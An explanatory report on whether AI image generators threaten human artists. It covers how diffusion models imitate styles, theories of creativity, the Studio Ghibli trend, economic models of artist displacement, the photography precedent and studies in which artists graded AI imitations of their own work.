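# Do AI image generators threaten human artists? The evidence on copied styles, originality and lost work

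## The two claims and how image generators imitate a style

Text-to-image tools generate a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The public has had them since 2022. They take seconds and can work in many styles, from Impressionism to the manner of one living illustrator. A style is the set of recurring features by which people recognise the work of an artist, a studio or a movement. Style imitation means making a new picture that shares those features without copying any one existing picture. The best-known example is from March 2025, when ChatGPT users turned family photographs into scenes that looked like films by Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation house.

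Arguments about AI image generators often mix two separate claims. One is that AI images are artistic innovation, meaning a new way of making or seeing pictures that has artistic value. The other is that the generators displace artists, meaning that artists lose commissions, income or jobs because of AI images.

Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose a restaurant owner wants a menu cover in a familiar storybook style and gets it from an image generator instead of an illustrator. The illustrator has lost a job, even if nobody thinks the cover is new or good. Now suppose a few artists use the tools to make a kind of picture nobody had made before, and sell it to people who would never have hired an illustrator. That would be innovation, but no illustrator would lose a commission. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. A museum show of AI art, for example, isn't evidence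 about whether illustrators are losing work.

### From noise to a picture

Most of the tools that researchers have been able to study closely are diffusion models. Their training starts from a huge collection of pictures with captions. The training program takes a picture, mixes random noise into it, and has a neural network estimate the noise. For a single pixel the mixing looks like this:

noisy value = a × original value + b × noise, where a² + b² = 1

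If a pixel has brightness 0.5, the random noise value is −1, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the noisy pixel is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. If the network estimates the noise correctly, the program can recover the original brightness: (−0.5 + 0.8) / 0.6 = 0.5. If the network estimates −0.9, the program recovers about 0.37, which is too dark. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce these errors across many pictures and noise levels.

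Generation runs the process in reverse, with no original to recover:

1. The program fills a canvas with pure noise. In Stable Diffusion and its relatives this canvas is a compressed stand-in for the picture, which keeps the computing cheap.
2. A text encoder, a separate network, converts the prompt into lists of numbers, one list for each word or piece of a word.
3. The denoising network estimates the noise in the canvas, given those numbers, and the program removes some of it.
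4. The program repeats the third step, typically a few dozen times.
5. A decoder expands the compressed canvas into pixels.

The generator repeats this process because its first estimates are poor. Near-pure noise could become many different pictures, so the early steps settle little more than the rough layout and large areas of colour. Later steps fill in edges and texture. The same prompt gives a different picture if the starting noise is different. Many generators also compute each estimate twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference so that the picture matches the prompt more closely.

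The finished model contains only the numbers set during training, not a collection of pictures to cut and paste from. Models do sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly, mostly when it occurred many times in the data. Not every current tool is a pure diffusion model. OpenAI described the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025 as autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece in sequence. Users still enter words and get a picture that fits them.

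### Words for subject, words for style

A prompt such as "a painting of a giraffe in the Analytical Cubism style" contains a subject and a style, but nobody labels them for the model. Both affect the image through the same mechanism, cross-attention, in which the network computes how much weight to give each word at each generation step and for each location in the image.

Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025), in *The Cow of Rembrandt*, used these weights to map which parts of a picture each word influences. They combined 80 everyday subjects with 50 styles (23 artists and 27 movements) in four phrasings to make 16,000 prompts, and ran them through Stable Diffusion XL, a model that anyone can download. For each picture, they marked the area where the subject word had a strong influence and the area where the style word did. They measured the overlap by dividing the area common to both by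 the total area covered. If the subject word covers 30 squares of a grid and the style word 40, with 10 squares in common, the overlap is 10/60, or about 0.17. Their baseline was the average overlap between either word and the rest of the prompt.

The image areas affected by subject and style words overlapped less than the baseline, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. Typically, the word "giraffe" affected the animal, while the style word affected the background and the rest of the surface. But the gap was 0.43 for "giraffe" and only 0.03 for "person", and it was smaller for abstract movements than for figurative ones. Rembrandt was the only artist with a negative gap, at −0.07, so his name and the subject tended to affect the same areas. A prompt for a cow in Rembrandt's style produced a cow in clothes. A prompt for a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women,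 produced a carrot with a woman beside it.

The paper's abstract describes an "emergent understanding" of the difference between content and style, but the maps don't support that claim. They show where a word had influence but not what it did there, and they come from one model. The odd cases are more useful. An artist's name in a prompt evidently brings in the subjects the artist kept returning to as well as the surface style (colour, texture, line and finish), because the training pictures never separated subject from style.

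### Three ways to obtain a style

The easiest way to imitate a style is to name it in the prompt, but how well this works depends on the model's training data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists publicly available internet data as a training source, along with material from partners, users and the company's own trainers. Such data covers a painter well if their work fills labelled online collections, but it may not cover an illustrator with forty pictures on a personal site. A company can also block an artist's name.

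Supplying a reference picture gets round both obstacles. According to Midjourney's help page *Style Reference*, the feature copies an image's colours, medium, textures and lighting, but not its objects or people. This is close to a definition of surface style. A weight from 0 to 1,000 (100 by default) sets how strongly the reference counts. Adobe's *Style Reference Images* documents a similar control that runs from 1 to 100. The reference is an extra input alongside the prompt and does not change the model. Instead of a picture, Midjourney users can also enter a numerical code for a look from the company's internal library, or have the program choose a code at random. Either way, they get a consistent style without having named it or found it in anyone's portfolio.

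The third way is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of pictures, such as one artist's portfolio. The model repeats the noise-estimating exercise on a few dozen images, often with an invented word in the captions that later calls up the style. A common shortcut leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on file, which people can share. Adobe opened a consumer version to the public in March 2026. Users train it on 10 to 30 of their own images, according to eWeek's *Adobe Firefly Expands Image and Video Generation With Custom AI Models* (2026). For illustration, it is meant to keep line weight, fills and colour consistent, according to The Decoder's *Adobe Firefly now bundles 30 AI models*. Adobe's *Train Firefly Custom Models (beta)* presents the feature as a way for artists to extend their own style. With a downloadable model, however,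 there is no technical barrier to using someone else's portfolio, and so few pictures are needed that the artist need not be famous.

### The tools from 2022 to late 2026

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in 2022, and Midjourney opened to the public that July. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and modify. In October, the subscription service NovelAI added a generator for anime-style pictures. Researchers later used that launch to study how human artists on art-sharing sites responded.

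All these model lines have advanced considerably. Midjourney's *Version*, its model list, dates V6 to December 2023, V7 to April 2025 and V8.1 to 30 April 2026. Midjourney's sister series for anime and illustration reached its eighth version on 24 November 2026, according to niji・journey's *Welcome to Niji 8!* (2026). NovelAI built its third generation on Stable Diffusion XL, trained its fourth from scratch, and now offers a fifth that can lay out a whole comic page in one image, according to NovelAI's *Image Generation Models*.

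General-purpose assistants arrived later and now produce huge numbers of images. OpenAI followed its viral ChatGPT image generator of early 2025 with an improved model that December, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. It released Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026), and set 12 May as the retirement date for DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported that users were making more than 3 billion images a week and promised a model that was better at reflecting visual styles. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), which announced the current version, put the figure at 4 billion a week.

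Google's rival series began in August 2025 with Nano Banana. The Pro version, released that November, could produce clean lettering inside pictures, which image models had struggled with for years, according to Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025). Google moved its Pics app to Nano Banana 2.1 from 16 November 2026, according to Gangwar's *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (2026). Microsoft also has an image model, which ranked second on the Arena text-to-image leaderboard in August 2026, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026).

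These dates matter because research lags the tools by a year or more. A study whose data end in 2023 observed artists competing with software that often drew hands badly and could rarely spell the words on a shop sign. If the study found little effect on some kind of work, that finding may not hold for the models of late 2026.

### Measuring likeness between pictures

Researchers who study copying and originality use embeddings to measure how similar two pictures are. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a vision model uses to represent a picture. Pictures that the model treats as similar get lists that, as vectors, point in similar directions. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel doesn't work, because shifting a picture slightly to the left changes nearly every pixel even though it looks almost the same to a viewer.

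The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the lengths of both lists. If embeddings had only two numbers, picture A might be (3, 4), B (4, 3) and C (4, −3). Each has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. For A and B, the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, and dividing by 5 × 5 gives a similarity of 0.96. For A and C, they add up to 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0. The scale runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite).

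A picture's novelty, meaning how much it differs from earlier ones, can then be measured as 1 minus its similarity to the closest earlier picture. If B is the closest earlier picture to A, the novelty of A is 0.04.

A similarity score depends on the vision model used to compute it, and a score of 0.96 does not mean that 96% of an image was copied. A model trained to match pictures with captions responds strongly to subject, so it may give two cats in quite different styles a higher similarity score than a cat and a harbour by the same artist. A high novelty score is not evidence of artistic value either, since a picture of random static could score very well.

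### Estimating an effect on artists

Another method, difference-in-differences, estimates how the arrival of AI images affected people. Researchers compare the change in a group exposed to AI images with the change in a less exposed group. Only comparing artists before and after the arrival is not enough, because their activity also changes for other reasons, such as a site losing popularity, a recession or the end of the school holidays.

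Suppose artists whose style the tools imitate well go from 10 posts a month to 8, while artists whose style the tools imitate badly go from 10 to 9. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, (8 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −1 post a month.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI images. Researchers can't observe that outcome, but they can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the tools appeared, which makes the assumption more believable without proving it. If the exposed artists were already heading for 8.5 posts and the others for 9, the true effect is only −0.5, and the method overstates it. The method can also understate the effect. If AI images reduced the supposedly unexposed artists' output by half a post each, then other causes account for a decline of only 0.5, and the true effect on the exposed group is −1.5.

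### Which artists

"Artists" covers people who earn money from pictures in very different ways, and some who earn none. Fine artists sell works under their own name, often through galleries, to buyers who care who made them. Illustrators take commissions from publishers, magazines, advertisers and private clients. Concept artists design characters, places and objects for games and films before production begins, and much of their work is never made public. Stock-image makers upload pictures to online libraries, where many customers can license the same file and few look at the maker's name. Hobbyists draw for pleasure and post their work on sharing sites, though some also sell commissioned work.

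One person can belong to several of these groups, but a single data source rarely covers more than one. Sales records from a stock library don't include concept art, and official job statistics tend to miss an illustrator's occasional freelance work. This report also distinguishes three outcomes. Substitution occurs when buyers or viewers choose AI images instead of human-made ones. Crowding out is a fall in human production or participation caused by the arrival of AI images. Displacement is the loss of commissions, income or employment. A hobbyist who stops posting because AI pictures have swamped the site has been crowded out, but has been displaced only if those posts used to bring in paid commissions.

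## When imitation could count as innovation, and when it could cost artists work

Almost every picture from an image generator is new in the sense that no identical picture existed before, but the same is true of almost every holiday snapshot. Artistic innovation requires more than that, and the philosophy of creativity can partly explain how much more.

### Three kinds of creativity

Boden (2009), a cognitive scientist, defined creativity in *Computer Models of Creativity* as the ability to come up with ideas that are novel and valuable, and counted pictures as ideas. She separated two meanings of "novel". An idea is psychologically novel if it is new to the person who has it, and historically novel if nobody has ever had it before. A child who discovers that blue and yellow paint make green has had a creative idea in the psychological sense only. People who call AI images an artistic innovation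 are claiming that the images are historically novel.

Boden described three ways of reaching a new idea. Combinational creativity puts familiar things together in an unfamiliar way, as collage does. In exploratory creativity, the artist works within an accepted style, which Boden treats as a space with rules, most of them unspoken, and explores what it contains. Transformational creativity alters or drops one of the rules, so that artists can make things the old style ruled out. European painters, for example, mostly showed an object from one viewpoint until the Cubists dropped that rule.

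Style imitation can't be transformational, because it succeeds only by following the style's rules. But Boden thought the vast majority of historically creative work by professional artists was exploratory, so a picture in a borrowed style could still be an innovation if it showed something in the style that nobody had found before.

The boundary is also blurred. Even a small change of rule makes new pictures possible, so somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. Somebody also has to judge value, by standards that change over time. Boden's example is van Gogh, who sold only one painting in his lifetime. A novelty score calculated from embeddings can't measure how fundamental a change is or how valuable the result is.

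A picture can be too new to belong to a style. In 1991 Karl Sims wrote a program that "bred" pictures by randomly altering the small programs that drew them, while a person chose which ones to breed from. Some changes were so drastic that a picture didn't visibly resemble its parents. Boden pointed out that the program kept producing new pictures but couldn't sustain a style for anyone to explore. The sculptor William Latham allowed only small changes in a similar program, and got pictures that he couldn't have imagined himself but that still looked like his work. Similarly, a startling output from an image generator starts a style only if somebody goes on to develop it.

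### Style and pastiche

Whether a generator can reproduce a style depends on what a style is. In *Stylistic Analysis*, Munsterberg starts from the idea that works share a style if they have enough visible features in common for a number of people to recognise the combination. If style is nothing more than this, a generator that reproduces those features has reproduced the style.

In his 1953 essay "Style", quoted in a caa.reviews survey of his work, the art historian Meyer Schapiro defines style as a system of forms that shows "the personality of the artist and the broad outlook of a group". For Schapiro, a style also communicates a group's religious, social and moral values. Anyone can now generate a picture of a Gothic altarpiece without sharing any of the beliefs of the people who worshipped at the real ones. By Schapiro's definition, the picture has the forms of the style, but the outlook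 they show is not that of the person who generated it. Leitch and Chen (2025), in *Unlimited Editions*, also argue that style is more than appearance. They describe it as the resolution of a creative struggle in which artists wrestle with their influences, and someone using a generator gets that resolution without going through the struggle.

Human artists have openly imitated styles for centuries. *The Art That Poses Back* (Dinu, Mihail and colleagues, 2026) traces the word for this, pastiche, to the Italian *pasticcio*, a pie of meat and pasta in which the cook makes something new from recognisable ingredients. Its examples range from Giorgio Vasari, who imitated Raphael and Michelangelo in the Renaissance, to the postmodern artist Sherrie Levine. The term used to imply a lack of creativity, but now it more often implies a tribute.

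Another of their examples, Marcel Duchamp's *L.H.O.O.Q.* of 1919, is a Mona Lisa with a moustache. Nearly everything the viewer sees is Leonardo's, but the work is a landmark of modern art because the idea of presenting a defaced masterpiece as a work in its own right was new. So a work can look derivative and still be innovative. But this kind of innovation is hard to repeat, because the idea is no longer new the second time.

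### Choices, intentions and the person at the keyboard

The best-known argument against AI art comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (Chiang, 2024) starts from the premise that art results from making a great many choices. A ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices, conscious or not, while a hundred-word prompt takes about a hundred. The program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging the choices other people have made, which gives something bland, or by mimicking one particular artist, which gives something derivative. Chiang thinks the same holds for painting, although a painter's choices are harder to count.

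Boucher, an artist who paints and also makes pictures with AI, disputes Chiang's count of the choices each involves. For an AI picture, Boucher has to think about who is in it, their expressions, the weather, the viewpoint and the lens, but when a painting is going well, Boucher is hardly aware of choosing anything. The point about painting does little to weaken Chiang's argument, since Chiang includes unconscious choices. The point about AI pictures does show that a careful prompt contains more decisions than "a knight fights a dragon", though still far fewer than a canvas full of brushstrokes.

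A bigger problem for Chiang is that the number of choices is a poor guide to innovation. Duchamp made very few when he drew a moustache on a print of the Mona Lisa, while a meticulous copy of a Vermeer takes thousands without being innovative.

Chiang also accepts that a person who gained fine control over a generator through many sessions would deserve to be called an artist. His example is the film director Bennett Miller, who used DALL-E 2 to make pictures that the Gagosian gallery exhibited. Miller wrote detailed prompts, had the program revise the results repeatedly, and generated more than 100,000 images to arrive at 20. Chiang objects to getting a lot of picture for a little effort, which he takes to be the selling point of these products, and he suspected that OpenAI had no interest in serving users like Miller. Some companies do offer style weights, reference pictures and custom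 models, which give a patient user more to decide, but most users are not patient, and the objection still applies to them.

In *Can Computers Create Art?*, Hertzmann (2018) reached a similar conclusion about software with a different argument. Aaron Hertzmann is a computer scientist at Adobe, which sells an image generator, though he wrote the essay in a personal capacity and before text-to-image tools were in general use. He argues that art is a social act, like giving a present, and that only beings that others see as worthy of empathy and ethical consideration can perform it. He therefore credits computer art to the people who use the computer. He still held this view when he spoke to Bauman (2026) in *Aaron Hertzmann on Caring about People*, saying, "Treating computers as artists means treating computers as people."

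Hertzmann's theory of who makes art requires little of an artist. A painter who paints the same landscape for tourists year after year qualifies, and so does a child drawing for its parents. The theory rules out the software as an innovator but leaves open whether the person using it is one.

Defenders of AI images have three main replies. One is that human artists also learn by imitating. They do, but a student copies a Raphael for practice, and the copy matters because of what the student goes on to paint. Harold Cohen, a painter who spent decades writing a drawing program called AARON, came to think its main shortcoming was that making art didn't change it. Hertzmann quotes him: "The human artist is modified in the act of making art." A company can retrain a model, and an artist can fine-tune one, but generating a picture in somebody's style doesn't by itself change the model. This reply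 shows that imitation can lead to innovation, which few people deny.

Another reply is that new combinations of old material can be innovative. Boden would agree, since she gives Kurt Schwitters's collages as an example of historical creativity. But she thought combination was the hardest of the three kinds for a computer to do well. She wrote in 2009 that a program can produce unfamiliar combinations "until kingdom come", and that the difficulty is in finding the few worth having, which takes a rich knowledge of culture. Today's models contain far more of that knowledge than any program she could test, so this looks more like a limit of older software than a permanent one.

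A person can still do the finding, so the strongest reply is that the innovator is whoever prompts the generator and selects from its pictures, as Miller did in choosing 20 out of 100,000. *Is Generative AI in Aesthetics Really New?* (2025) argues that visual works of every kind have properties that nobody could have planned from the outset, so crediting people with AI pictures they didn't foresee may be less odd than it seems. Watercolour runs, for example, and the painter decides whether to keep the result. On this view, a person can innovate with an image generator, but the innovation has to show in what they did with the tool.

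Even Chiang's critics don't necessarily go further than that. Wong (2024) argues in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* that AI art is real but "isn't revolutionary". In the Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), Chiang compares the potential of generative AI in creative writing to scanography, a niche genre in which artists make pictures with digital scanners. A niche genre can contain real innovations, but they are unlikely to be the typical output of a product with a mass audience.

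### The Studio Ghibli pictures

OpenAI released the image generator in GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 March 2025. Pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli went viral, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company had added a million users in an hour (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026, *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*).

Suppose a father uploads a photograph of his two children on a beach and asks an image generator to redraw it in the Ghibli style. The poses and composition come from the photograph, and the colours, line and simplified faces come from the studio's films. The picture is new, and it may well be the first time the father has seen his family drawn. In Boden's terms, it combines two familiar things and is psychologically novel.

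Historically, much less about the Ghibli portraits was new. The look came from the studio, and turning a photograph into a picture in a known style wasn't new either. Hertzmann's essay describes 2016 research that did this with a neural network, and the popular phone app Prisma that followed. Once the first few Ghibli portraits had circulated, each later user did the same thing with a different family. There was little exploration, because the photograph determined what the picture would show, and no transformation, because a picture that broke the studio's rules would not have been what the user asked for.

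Some users could have done better than this. Someone who gave a photograph of a police raid the look of a gentle children's film would be making a meaningful combination, because the look would clash with the subject. As with Duchamp, the innovation would be in the idea and would belong to the person who had it first.

The father's picture does better by Hertzmann's standard, because sending it to the children's grandmother would be a social act. The picture could then count as art as much as a child's drawing on the fridge does. So the Ghibli pictures could be art in Hertzmann's sense without being artistic innovation. The engineering was new in March 2025, and so was the number of people who could make such pictures in a minute or so.

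Animators' objections were about consent and respect, and would apply even if the pictures had been highly original. Megumi Ishitani, a director on the anime series *One Piece*, called the pictures "unauthorized" and said that they "tarnish" Ghibli and treat it as something of little value. These objections came from individuals, and Studio Ghibli had not issued an official response as of April 2025, according to Kim and colleagues.

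OpenAI told the press at the time that ChatGPT refused to imitate individual living artists but allowed broader studio styles, which people had used to make original fan creations. The distinction is shaky in this case because Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded Studio Ghibli and directed many of its best-known films, was alive, and many viewers see the Ghibli style as his. Most of the pictures were also less original than OpenAI's description suggested.

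The users have a better case. They could say that they were paying tribute to films they loved, as pastiche usually does, and that they could finally have a kind of picture they couldn't draw or afford. The promise of wider access to art is old. Leitch and Chen write that visitors to the 1893 Chicago World's Fair admired mass-produced copies of masterworks that were supposed to democratise art. But this defence is about access and pleasure, and a person can accept it fully without thinking that the pictures broke new ground.

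### A substitute only has to satisfy the buyer

Probably very few of those families would otherwise have hired an illustrator, but some would have, because some artists sell family portraits drawn in anime styles. Whether such an artist loses work depends on what the customer will settle for, not on Boden's or Chiang's arguments.

Suppose a customer thinks a hand-drawn portrait is worth $300 and an AI version $150. The artist charges $200 and the AI picture costs $5. Buying from the artist leaves the customer $100 better off (300 − 200), and buying the AI picture leaves them $145 better off (150 − 5). The customer therefore chooses the AI picture, even though they believe the artist's would be twice as good. They don't mind that the AI picture is derivative, and that may even be its main attraction, since a customer who asks for a familiar style wants the picture to look familiar.

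Cheap pictures also bring in people who were never customers before. Economists call this market expansion, as opposed to business stealing, which is taking customers from existing sellers. Both can happen at once. Suppose artists sell 100 portraits a year at $200 each, for $20,000 in all, and then AI portraits arrive at $5. Thirty of the artists' customers switch. A thousand people who would never have paid $200 buy an AI portrait, and 20 of them like it so much that they later commission a hand-drawn one as well.

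| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-drawn portraits | 100 | 100 − 30 + 20 = 90 |
| AI portraits | 0 | 1,030 |
| Artists' income | $20,000 | $18,000 |
| Total spending on portraits | $20,000 | $23,150 |

People now own about eleven times as many new portraits, and total spending is up by almost 16%, but the artists have lost 10% of their income. If 40 of the new buyers, rather than 20, had gone on to commission an artist, the artists would have gained 10%. We therefore can't tell from growth in the market for images whether artists are better off unless we also know who receives the money. Kim and colleagues make this point about Pixiv, a large Japanese art-sharing site, where AI pictures can raise the site's revenue by enlarging its audience even while they draw attention away from human artists.

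The effect on artists depends heavily on who supplies the added demand. If the artists in the example had sold all the AI portraits themselves, they would have received the full $23,150, minus the cost of the tools. But customers who can make a portrait by typing a prompt have little reason to buy one from an artist.

Artists who do adopt the tools face another problem. If an illustrator needs 20 hours for a book cover without AI and 5 hours with it, that illustrator benefits as long as fees don't fall as fast as hours. But if all illustrators work four times as fast, publishers have to order four times as many covers to keep the same number of illustrators busy. Demand for some things grows that much when they get cheaper, but demand for book covers probably won't, because a book needs only one and cheaper covers won't lead publishers to bring out four times as many books.

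How well an AI picture can substitute for an artist's work depends largely on whether the buyer cares who made it. Collectors care and won't accept a lookalike, but most stock-image customers don't, so stock images are an obvious place to look for losses. Studios that buy concept art are somewhere in between. They may want a particular artist's imagination for the main characters but be happy to generate the crates and doorways.

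### Li's model of human and AI creators

In the working paper *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?*, the finance scholar Jiasun Li (2024) argues that AI can't completely replace human creators, however good it gets. The argument is based on a well-known paradox about stock markets. If prices already reflected all information, nobody would pay to do research, and then prices couldn't reflect the information. Likewise, if AI supplied all the content people wanted, nobody would take the trouble to create anything new, and AI would have only old material to learn from.

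In the model, each person gets content in one of two ways. They can create it themselves, which brings a benefit R at a cost C, or use AI, which brings a benefit r at a lower cost c. The benefit of AI depends on λ (lambda), the share of people who create, because AI learns from what they make. Li assumes that r is zero if nobody creates and almost equal to R if everybody does. People switch to whichever option pays better, until the two pay the same:

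R − C = r(λ) − c

Suppose, for illustration, that R = 10, C = 4, c = 1 and r = 10λ, where λ is the share of people who create. Creating is then worth 10 − 4 = 6, and using AI is worth 10λ − 1. The two are equal when λ = 0.7, so humans and AI coexist, with 70% of people creating. If only half of people created, using AI would be worth 4, and some users would go back to creating. If 90% did, using AI would be worth 8, and some creators would give up creating.

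But coexistence can be very lopsided. If AI improves so that it gets more out of the same human work, with r = 10√λ, then λ falls to 0.49. With a still better AI, for which r = 10λ^0.1, it falls to about 0.03. Li's "resounding no" to complete replacement holds in all three cases, but in the last one about 97% of people have stopped creating. *What a seminal economics paper tells us about the future of creativity* (2024), an article from Li's own university, George Mason, suggests that creatives can "take comfort" from the model, but in the last case that applies only to those who expect to be among the 3% still creating.

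Li also mistakenly writes that the human share falls when AI becomes more expensive to use. The equation gives the opposite result, as one would expect. If c rises from 1 to 2 in the first example, λ rises from 0.7 to 0.8.

Li's model assumes a single kind of content, so it doesn't describe the remaining human creators as specialists in profitable niches that AI hasn't absorbed yet. Li leaves varied content for future research, and the word "niche" appears only in an explanation that Li had ChatGPT write for the introduction. Everyone who creates in the model does so for their own use, so it has no professional artists and can't predict commissions or pay.

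For pictures, the weakest assumption is that AI is worthless once people stop creating. That is reasonable for news, which is out of date within a day. But a model that has already learned from centuries of paintings can keep producing storybook foxes for as long as anyone wants them. If old pictures alone make AI worth 8 in the example, so that r = 8 + 2λ, then using AI is worth at least 7 while creating is still worth 6. Nobody creates, so coexistence is no longer guaranteed. Li names a different exception, AI that learns directly from the physical world, and accepts that the conclusion might change in that case.

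*Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* also finds that human and AI content can reach a stable balance, but it uses a different model, a generalised version of the Tullock contest from economics. In the basic version, a contestant's chance of winning a prize equals their share of the total effort, so an artist who contributes 3 units out of 10 has a 30% chance of winning. Neither model estimates how many artists would still make a living.

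### What photography did to painters

Hertzmann, who takes his facts from histories by Scharf and Rosenblum, describes several trades that did not survive the arrival of photography. Painting did survive, although the painter Paul Delaroche reportedly declared it dead when he saw an early photograph in 1839. People who expect artists to come through the arrival of AI image generators well often point to this example.

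Before 1839 only the rich could afford a painted portrait, and other people bought silhouettes that craftsmen cut from black paper. Photography largely replaced the silhouette and took much of the trade in painted portraits. In 1863 Henri Le Secq, a painter and photographer, said that photography had "killed portraiture especially", which had once been the artist's livelihood. By 1850, photographs of Rome's ruins had completely replaced the etchings and lithographs that tourists used to buy. This evidence comes from testimony at the time and the judgement of later historians, not from a count of painters out of work. But it fits the logic of substitution, since the camera provided more cheaply the likeness or record that these people had been selling.

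Painters whose buyers wanted something else did better, and some moved further away from realism. Van Gogh wrote to his brother that a perfect reflection of reality would be no more than a photograph. Edvard Munch said he didn't fear the camera as long as nobody could use it in heaven or hell. Hertzmann thinks photography was probably one of the major catalysts of modern art. Photography also became an art form itself, but its first exhibition at an American art museum was in 1910, 71 years after Delaroche's remark and too late to help a portraitist who lost his sitters in the 1850s.

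Many portraitists kept earning a living by becoming photographers. Cheap portraits greatly enlarged the market, and portraitists had the skills to do the new work of running studios and posing customers. An image generator needs no operator apart from the customer, so a similar boom in pictures may create far less work.

The comparison with photography fails in other ways too. Chiang accepts that photography became an art as people discovered how many choices a photographer makes, but he doubts that a text prompt offers anything similar. Hertzmann, who generally defends the comparison, told Bauman that people could always tell a photograph from a painting, but often can't tell an AI picture from one made by older methods. A painter in 1860 could use that visible difference to sell work, while an illustrator today may have to prove that a picture was made without AI.

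The camera also did not need anybody's paintings to work, while image generators learn from artists' pictures and can then compete with the same artists. This makes it harder for artists to escape the competition by changing style. Painters who gave up realism could work in styles that cameras could not produce, but when an illustrator develops a new look today, somebody may fine-tune a model on the first thirty pictures.

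## How closely the tools copy an artist's style

Thirty pictures may be enough to fine-tune a model on an illustrator's new style, but the copies can't do the illustrator much harm unless they are fairly good. Researchers have tested their quality by asking artists and by calculating how similar the copies are to the originals. The calculations are much easier to misread than the artists' opinions, although they look more objective.

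### Twelve artists grade their imitators

Twelve contemporary artists from Romania, Bulgaria, France, Austria and the United Kingdom each gave Dinu and colleagues three works for ChatGPT to imitate. The 36 originals included paintings, drawings, sculptures and installations. ChatGPT made two new pictures from each. The prompt, which was always the same, asked for the artist's spirit, technique and style but a "different composition and concept", with the artist still recognisable. A few months later, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues repeated the test on the same originals with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and its Nano Banana image model (*Back to Back with a Copy*, 2026).

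The artists graded the imitations of their own work from 1 to 10:

| Average grade | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable as the artist's own style | 3.58 | 4.99 |
| Artistic value | 4.83 | 4.26 |

Gemini's pictures were noticeably closer to the artists' styles, but their grade was still below the middle of the scale. The artists also considered them slightly worse as art.

These averages come from only twelve people, most of them from the same gallery, and their grades varied widely. The artists knew that a machine had made the pictures. They also graded Gemini's set after ChatGPT's, so they may have been comparing the two. Nobody asked a human painter to attempt the same task, so we don't know what grade a skilled student would have got if given one photograph of a sculpture and told to make something different in the same style.

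The comments are more informative than the grades. Ion Grigorescu deliberately left his painting *Măriuca* looking unfinished. ChatGPT's version left only the bed cover that way and filled in everything else. Tom Chamberlain builds up drawings by erasing and redrawing marks until the surface is almost ethereal, and the imitation had none of that depth. "They make me want more hand, more touch," Chamberlain said. Ciprian Mureșan's *Pioneers* shows communist youth as rebels and villains, to mock the Romanian propaganda of the 1980s. The prompt did ask for a different concept, but both tools turned the youth into patriotic drummers, the kind of image Mureșan was mocking.

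Philip Patkowitsch, by contrast, said Gemini's pictures presented the work better than the originals did, but only because they reused parts of the originals, which could be copyright infringement. The tools also mixed artists up. ChatGPT put a version of Grigorescu's *Măriuca* into an imitation of Patkowitsch's work, presumably because it had processed *Măriuca* earlier. Gemini's imitations sometimes drifted towards the styles of famous artists such as Egon Schiele.

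Too much finish was also a problem in a larger test. In *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles*, Asperti, George and colleagues (2025) gave 12 generators 73 prompts for historical painting styles, then showed about 600 people a mixture of the results and real paintings. People took about 28% of the AI pictures for human work, even though the researchers had hand-picked the best ones. Asperti and colleagues blame excessive sharpness more than any lack of detail. But participants judged only whether a person had made each picture, and a picture can pass that test without resembling any particular painter's work.

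### The "compositional gap"

Dinu and colleagues also ran every picture through five vision models. For each one they calculated the cosine distance between originals and imitations, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so a lower number means a closer match. The results for the two tools were:

| Vision model | Meant to capture | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaIN-Style | texture and colour | 0.063 | 0.064 |
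| CLIP | subject and concept | 0.197 | 0.167 |
| ResNet50 | features typical of artistic styles | 0.454 | 0.441 |
| DINOv2 | composition and fine detail | 0.463 | 0.461 |
| VGG19 | overall perceptual likeness | 0.674 | 0.699 |

The texture measure records the average strength of each of 960 visual features across a picture and how much that strength varies, but not where the feature occurs. Because the texture distance was tiny and the composition distance was about seven times as large, Dinu and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had matched the artists' textures and colours but largely failed to reproduce their compositions. They called this the "Compositional Gap" and, after getting nearly the same numbers from Gemini, described it as inherent to the task.

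The composition distances may well be large because the prompt asked for a different composition. We therefore can't tell from these numbers whether a tool failed to copy the artist's composition or succeeded in following the instructions.

Comparing 0.063 with 0.463 is also invalid, because distances from different vision models have no common scale. Suppose one model gives two pictures the lists (3, 1) and (1, 3). Their similarity is 0.6, so the distance is 0.4. Another model adds 5 to every number, which gives (8, 6) and (6, 8). The difference between the lists is the same, but the similarity is now 0.96 and the distance is 0.04. The texture measure has a similar problem because its averages and spreads are never negative. All its lists therefore point in broadly the same direction, and nearly any two pictures will score as close.

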